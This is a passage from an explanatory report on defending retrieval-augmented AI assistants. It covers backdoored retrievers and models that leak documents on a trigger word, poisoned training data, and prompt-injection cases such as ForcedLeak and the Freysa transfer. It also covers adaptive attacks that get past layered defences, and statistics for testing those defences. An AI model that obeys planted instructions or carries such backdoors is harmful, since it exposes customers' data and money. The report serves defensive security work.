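Further training on clean examples left a gap of at least 23 points between ordinary and triggered questions. Xu, Hua and Xiao also made the backdoors harder for several detectors to identify.

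A backdoored retriever could hide the retailer's returns policy whenever a question names a particular product. The policy page would still be correct, with a valid source and no hidden text. None of the defences in the coverage table checks the retriever, and voting depends on it to supply a majority of useful passages. A separate keyword search, like the one at Purdue, might still find the missing page, although the researchers didn't test this. The retailer could also compare results from two retrievers from different suppliers and investigate questions on which they disagree sharply.

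A backdoor in the language model can leak retrieved documents even if no one has tampered with the documents themselves. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, added poisoned examples to the data for fine-tuning medical assistants. The examples taught the model to repeat its retrieved documents whenever a trigger word appeared. With 5% of the data poisoned, Gemma 2B revealed documents word for word in 94.1% of attempts, averaged across four sets of medical questions. A version of the attack that paraphrased the documents succeeded 63.6% of the time and would get past a filter that looks for copied text.

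Before the poisoning, three existing prompt injection attacks attempting this kind of theft succeeded against the same model at most 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean data often made other models more resistant to those attacks too. The retailer could therefore test for leaks with known injection prompts, find few or none, and still have a model that leaks when it receives the trigger.

In a training set the size of Purdue's, 5% would be about 560 examples, so an attacker limited to five tickets per customer would need about 112 accounts. But Peng and colleagues also consider a company that downloads a model someone else has already fine-tuned for its industry. That company has no control over who contributed the examples, and its own ticket limit doesn't apply to them.

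Permission checks reduce the harm in both cases. A backdoored model can repeat only the documents that reach its prompt. If the retriever searches only the files that the logged-in customer may read, an attacker mostly retrieves their own receipts. The same backdoor would be far more damaging in a staff assistant that searches every upload.

### Moving private data from one stage to another

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good and The Bad* that attackers could extract text from the private documents in a RAG system, but that retrieval also reduced leakage of the model's training data. The reduction may occur because the model relies less on memorised text when it is given relevant passages.

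That finding can hold even though models in the other study drew on dangerous knowledge when given related documents, because the two studies measured different things. A model can explain a general process from memory without reproducing any particular training document.

The retailer could keep customers' details out of the fine-tuning data and retrieve them when needed. It can delete a document from an index much more easily than from a trained model, and it can check permissions for each question. But this helps only if those checks work. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation doesn't protect against retrieval that returns too much. Access rules for documents also don't protect a password that a developer has put in the system prompt. Natanzi and Tang recommend evaluating privacy across the whole application, because each of these leaks needs a different remedy.

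### What researchers have and haven't studied

The gaps in the coverage table were found by tracing four attacks. The survey by Xu and colleagues approaches the same issue by counting studies of RAG security. Of the 135 it covers, which appeared between May 2020 and April 2026, 64 mainly present attacks, 56 mainly present defences and 15 mainly evaluate them. The survey classifies each attack and defence by the first point at which it acts.

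| Where it first acts | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval, in the knowledge base | 42 | 4 |
| During retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval, when the model reads the passages | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private data, or control of access to it | 16 | 19 |

Xu and colleagues call the first row a stage mismatch, because most attacks begin before retrieval but few defences act that early. Two of the four defences in that row, including RAGForensics, trace a wrong answer to its source after the system has given it. Only two deal mainly with provenance and admission.

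They also describe a mismatch between the targets of attacks and those of defences and evaluations. Some attackers choose particular questions in advance, such as "How long do I have to return a kettle?" Others want to affect future questions they can't predict, or to extract as many unknown documents as possible. Of the 64 attacks, 31 have such a broad target, compared with 2 of the 56 defences and 1 of the 15 evaluations.

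Both of the broad defences, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, protect private data, so none of the 56 is mainly about poisoning that affects a whole topic. For example, a competitor could plant reviews that make a retailer's assistant slightly less favourable to one brand of kettle. Every answer might be correct, so a test that counts false answers would find nothing. The retailer would have to compare the average tone of hundreds of answers about that brand with earlier answers or with answers about other brands.

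The third problem is the signal mismatch described earlier. Filters look for unusual text, but attackers write fluent passages that fit the knowledge base. This worsens the stage mismatch, because many later defences rely on those filters to catch what admission checks miss.

The survey groups attacks and defences by when they act, so an attack can be in a different row from a defence built to resist it. For example, PoisonedRAG acts before retrieval, while RobustRAG, which researchers built to resist attacks like PoisonedRAG, acts after it. The ratio of 42 to 4 therefore doesn't mean that 38 attacks have no defence. In principle, any of the 33 defences that act during or after retrieval could work against an attack that began earlier.

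One defence can also stop many attacks. A rule that only certain employees may publish policies blocks any false policy page a customer writes, whatever its wording. Such rules are ordinary security practice and rarely lead to research papers, while each new way of writing a poisoned passage can lead to another paper. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how well companies protect themselves or how often criminals use each attack.

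Each defence is labelled by the threats its developers studied, but it may also stop others. Permission checks, for example, don't depend on predicting the question. The figure of 2 in 56 is better evidence of missing tests than of missing protection.

A different selection of papers could also have produced different ratios. Xu and colleagues used a language model to screen the literature, and experts then chose 132 of 552 eligible works and added three more. They describe their work as a qualitative synthesis and warn against treating the counts as exact measurements of the field. Still, the gap of 42 to 4 would probably remain after a moderate change in the selection, and it is a good reason to ask for more evidence about admission and provenance.

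### When one layer is enough

Some applications have so few entry points that one strong control covers most of the risk. Suppose the retailer offers a simpler assistant that uses 200 public help pages to answer questions. Only two trained employees can change the pages, and each must approve the other's edits. The assistant accepts no uploads, keeps no memory, has no tools and displays plain text without links or images. The retailer hasn't fine-tuned it on tickets.

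The assistant is now protected mainly by control over those 200 pages, which prevents a customer from planting a false policy or a hidden instruction for someone else to retrieve. The assistant can't issue refunds, send email or read private documents, so an attacker who tricks it can't use it to do these things. Natanzi and Tang draw the same distinction between a chatbot without tools, where a successful manipulation may produce forbidden text, and a connected agent, where it can become a command to read, write or send. Adding RobustRAG to the simpler assistant would slow it down and might make its answers worse, and an attacker has no obvious way to tamper with the pages it retrieves.

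Trustworthy documents don't remove every risk. An and colleagues found unsafe answers even when no attacker had altered the documents, and the backdoored retrievers also worked on documents that nobody had tampered with. An employee can also make a mistake that a colleague misses. These problems matter less for a kettle helpdesk than for a medical service, where one wrong answer could injure someone. The server still needs security updates, because an attacker who takes it over could change the pages or use it to reach other systems.

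A single layer can also be enough for one harm in a more complex application. The refund cap is an example if a separate payment service enforces it, the attacker can't change it and there is no other route to the money. The software can't catch a false answer in the same way unless the retailer keeps a separate, reliable record of its policies to check the answer against.

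## Measuring whether several layers protect better than one

When one layer isn't enough, the retailer has to decide whether another is worth adding. The coverage table shows which defences handle each attack, but not how often an attack that gets past one defence also gets past the next. The benefit of another layer depends on whether the layers face the same attack or guard different routes.

### Layers that face the same attack

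Suppose three filters examine the same poisoned warranty forms. The first misses 20% of them, the second 30% and the third 10%. If m₁ is the first filter's miss rate, the chance that all three miss a form is

P(all miss) = m₁ × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed)

If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three filters is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%. In the worst case, every form that gets past the third filter also gets past the other two, so 10% get through, the same as with the third filter alone.

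Real filters often share weaknesses. For example, a perplexity filter and a clustering filter both tend to miss a single fluent passage, so using both may add little. The retailer can check for this by measuring the second filter only on the forms that get past the first. If 200 of 1,000 test forms get past the first filter and 120 of those get past the second, the second filter misses 60% of them, double its usual rate.

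Even a 0.6% chance of success matters if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. A limit on uploads per customer may therefore protect the retailer as much as another filter would.

### Layers that guard different routes

Now suppose hidden instructions succeed 1% of the time in uploaded forms and 40% of the time in supplier emails, which nothing checks. An attacker who can use either route will choose email. If rᵢ is the success rate on route i, the attacker's best chance with one attempt is

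max(r₁, r₂, …)

Cutting the upload rate to 0.1% leaves this attacker's chance at 40%. It helps only against attackers who can't send convincing supplier emails.

An average success rate across many attack routes can hide one that is poorly defended. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested four defences for multi-agent systems, using 14 attack routes and 50 attack texts for each. The defences signed messages between agents, cleaned tool results, restricted privileges and watched for unusual behaviour. Together they cut the average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. But if all the remaining successes came from two of the 14 routes, attacks through those two would still work about 29% of the time.

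### What another layer costs honest customers

Each filter also stops some honest requests. If three filters each have a 2% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, together they stop

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

of honest requests. If they all flag the same requests, the figure is only 2%. Overlap is therefore good for false alarms and bad for misses.

The retailer should weigh what the third filter adds to the two it already has. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are attacks and the filters work independently with the miss rates above. The first two let through 0.6 attacks on average, and the third cuts this to 0.06. It also stops about 192 more legitimate requests, or roughly 355 for each extra attack it catches. The third filter could be worthwhile for large refunds, where an employee can review flagged requests, but probably not for questions about kettle colours.

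### Prompt injection: testing every combination

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three layers on a customer support chatbot. The first screens the user's message. The second scans retrieved passages for commands and marks them as less authoritative than the company's instructions. The third checks the reply before the user sees it.

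The test set had 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, and the results are averages over three models. The expected rate in the table is what the rate would be if each layer let through the same share of attacks whether or not the others were on. For all three layers, that is 71.4% × (44.2/71.4) × (51.8/71.4) × (38.6/71.4), or 17.3%.

| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if independent | Harmless questions blocked |
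|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0.0% |
| Message | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Passages | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Reply | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Message and passages | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Message and reply | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Passages and reply | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The full set of layers did better than it would have if each layer worked independently, so the layers seem to have caught partly different attacks. The message and reply checks together did slightly worse than expected, possibly because both use the same small embedding model, so text that gets past one may also get past the other.

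In Ahmed and colleagues' figures, the three layers cut the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points separately, which adds up to 79.6, but by only 60.1 points together. This contradicts their claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects.

Adding the message check to the other two layers appears to lower false alarms from 7.4% to 4.8%, although another check that can block questions would normally raise them. The difference is only about six questions out of 224, so it is weak evidence that extra layers reduce false alarms. The attacks came from a fixed set, and none targeted these defences.

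A layer's value can change greatly when another is present. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that a retrieval defence improved results by 0.435 on its own but by only 0.148 when a defence at the answering stage was already on. Both defences dealt with the same poisoned passages, so the retrieval defence had less left to correct.

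### Sanitising the training data and rewording the prompt

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) combined a defence at the training stage with one that works while the model is running. The study looked at models fine-tuned to write chip design code. Poisoned training examples taught the models to add a hidden malicious circuit when a prompt contained a trigger.

The first layer removes training examples whose circuits look suspicious and rewords the prompts of the rest. The second uses another language model to reword each user's prompt before it reaches the fine-tuned model, to try to destroy the trigger. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

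| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Sanitising the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording prompts at runtime | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Rewording prompts provided nearly all the protection, and sanitisation alone achieved very little. Rezakhani and colleagues don't report how much of the poison sanitisation removed, but Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small remainder may have been enough for the attack to work.

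It is unclear whether sanitisation added anything to rewording. With only 125 test prompts, the four-point gain for Qwen is about five prompts. The results for individual chip designs also average about 41% and 42% for rewording alone, not the 37% and 40% given in the text. On one type of design, adding sanitisation raised the attack's success rate from 12% to 28% for Qwen and from 20% to 32% for CodeLlama.

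Neither model lost much ability to write working code after training on the sanitised data. The retailer could similarly reword customers' messages to disrupt triggers hidden in its tickets, but it would have to check that order numbers and dates stayed the same.

### Training the retriever and testing each passage

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tested a two-layer defence unrelated to the RAGuard filter mentioned earlier. The first layer trains the retriever to rank false rewrites of a passage below the original. The second has the model answer once with all five retrieved passages and then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage i gets the score

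Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is missing. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again.

When 10% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time with no defence and 7.2% with the trained retriever. The attack never succeeded with the second layer, whether or not the retriever had been trained. The trained retriever also raised the share of questions for which the correct passage reached the top five from 26% to 31%. But at 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded more often with the trained retriever than with the ordinary one (9.1% against 6.1%).

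Once one layer reduces successful attacks to zero, the test can't show whether adding another improves security. Kumar and colleagues also had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack in each condition, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 1.6% in the largest condition and almost 9% in the smallest.

The attack was also much weaker than PoisonedRAG, and the main tests placed at most one poisoned passage among those retrieved. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one barely changes the answer, so the second layer may miss both. A clustering filter is instead more likely to miss a poisoned passage that appears alone. Combining it with the second layer might therefore work better than training the retriever, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

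### A full set of layers that often refuses

In *RAG-H* (2026), Ceraku built a defended assistant for security analysts. It checks the source of each new document, favours documents that other documents support, deletes suspected instructions and checks its own answers. If its confidence is low, it refuses to answer or refers the question to an analyst. The test used 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned.

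The defences lowered the median share of poisoned documents in the top five from about 0.6 to 0.4, or from about three documents to two, so poisoned documents were still common. Accuracy fell with and without poisoned documents because the scoring counted refusals and referrals as wrong. The defended system was faster overall, mainly because it often stopped early instead of writing a full answer.

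Ceraku compared only the complete system with an undefended one. Ceraku concludes that the checks on sources and retrieval helped more than those on answers, but this comparison can't show that. That would require switching the layers on and off separately.

### Later chances to stop an attack

Real attacks often take several steps after the model has been deceived. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents involving prompt injection and divides attacks into seven steps. The first two are getting the instruction into the prompt and overcoming the model's safety rules. The table lists the other five, with a control that could act at each and the review's rating of its burden on users.

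| Later step | Cases that included it | Possible control | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring what the system can reach | 1 | None found in the review | – |
| Persisting in memory or stored documents | About half | Ask the user before saving a memory | Medium |
| Fetching new commands from the attacker | 2 | Scan fetched text for instructions | Low |
| Spreading to another application, agent or user | 11 | Limit the tools available for each task | Medium |
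| Causing the final harm | 36 | Check that the action fits the user's task | Low |

None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three steps. Seven of the 12 from 2024 had at least four, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. The increase may partly reflect what researchers chose to investigate and publish, since many of the cases were demonstrations.

The ForcedLeak attack planted instructions for Salesforce's Agentforce in a web form that collects sales enquiries. The instructions stayed in the stored enquiry until the agent read them, then led it to send out customer records. The researchers received the data at an expired web domain they had bought for $5, which was still on the approved list. A check on the stored enquiry could have stopped the attack before the agent read the instructions, and an up-to-date list of approved domains could have stopped it afterwards.

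Other attacks give defenders fewer chances to intervene. In the Freysa case, someone used a false claim to persuade an agent to transfer $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Once the agent had accepted the claim, the transfer was the only step left. Controls on memory or on spreading between applications would not have stopped it, but a transfer limit could have reduced the loss.

The steps show where a control could have acted, but they don't show that it would have worked. Brodt and colleagues also find that the strongest preventive controls restrict what users can do. For instance, running an agent's actions in a sandbox prevents many kinds of harm but blocks some useful tasks.

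### When the attacker knows the layers

Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that looked strong in fixed tests. Using several layers may not help, because the attacker can search for an attack that all of them miss. Even if the layers failed independently on a fixed set of attacks, that result no longer applies when the attacker searches this way.

In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three layers cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% on 100 questions. But an attack adapted to the layers succeeded 62% of the time with all three and 56% with none. The layers also discarded a true document for 11 of the 100 questions when there was no attack.

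### Designing a sound test

The retailer should first state what the attacker knows and can do. Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets. For the retailer, that could mean someone who knows every filter and threshold but no employee's password, and who can use 20 customer accounts, 50 uploads and 500 messages. The attacker should have the same limits against every combination of layers and be free to design a new attack for each.

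Testing every combination of layers requires eight configurations for three layers and 64 for six. Testing only the undefended system, the full set, and the full set with each layer removed in turn requires fewer. In Ahmed and colleagues' results, removing the message check raised the attack success rate from 11.3% to 22.4%, removing the passage check raised it to 26.7%, and removing the reply check raised it to 31.5%. This approach can mislead if two layers do the same job, because removing either one alone will seem harmless.

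The test should track each attack through every stage and record the final result. Suppose that of 500 poisoned forms, 100 enter the knowledge base, the retriever returns 40, 10 change an answer and two lead to a refund. The end-to-end rates are 2% for false answers and 0.4% for refunds. The intermediate counts show where the attacks stopped, and the retailer should keep separate counts for uploads, emails and chat messages so that an average doesn't hide a weak route.

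The retailer also needs to run the same combinations on ordinary questions and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. AgentDojo similarly measures completed tasks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a three-layer defence cut attack success from 73.2% to 8.7% while keeping 94.3% of the original task performance.

The retailer should measure the slowest replies as well as the average delay, because a few very slow replies can annoy customers. Ahmed and colleagues' layers added a median of 61 milliseconds, but they added at least 97 milliseconds to 5% of requests. The team measured one request at a time, so a busy service could be slower. The retailer should also count extra model calls, which would make Kumar and colleagues' second layer expensive on a rented model.

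The results need confidence intervals. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 independent attempts without a success, and near-copies of one attack don't count as independent.

Detecting small differences between combinations takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 37% and 33%, the retailer would need about 2,200 separate attacks for each combination. Using the same attacks on both can reduce that number. Dahal and Xiong give ranges for how much each defence helped, and several include zero, which means the data were compatible with no effect.
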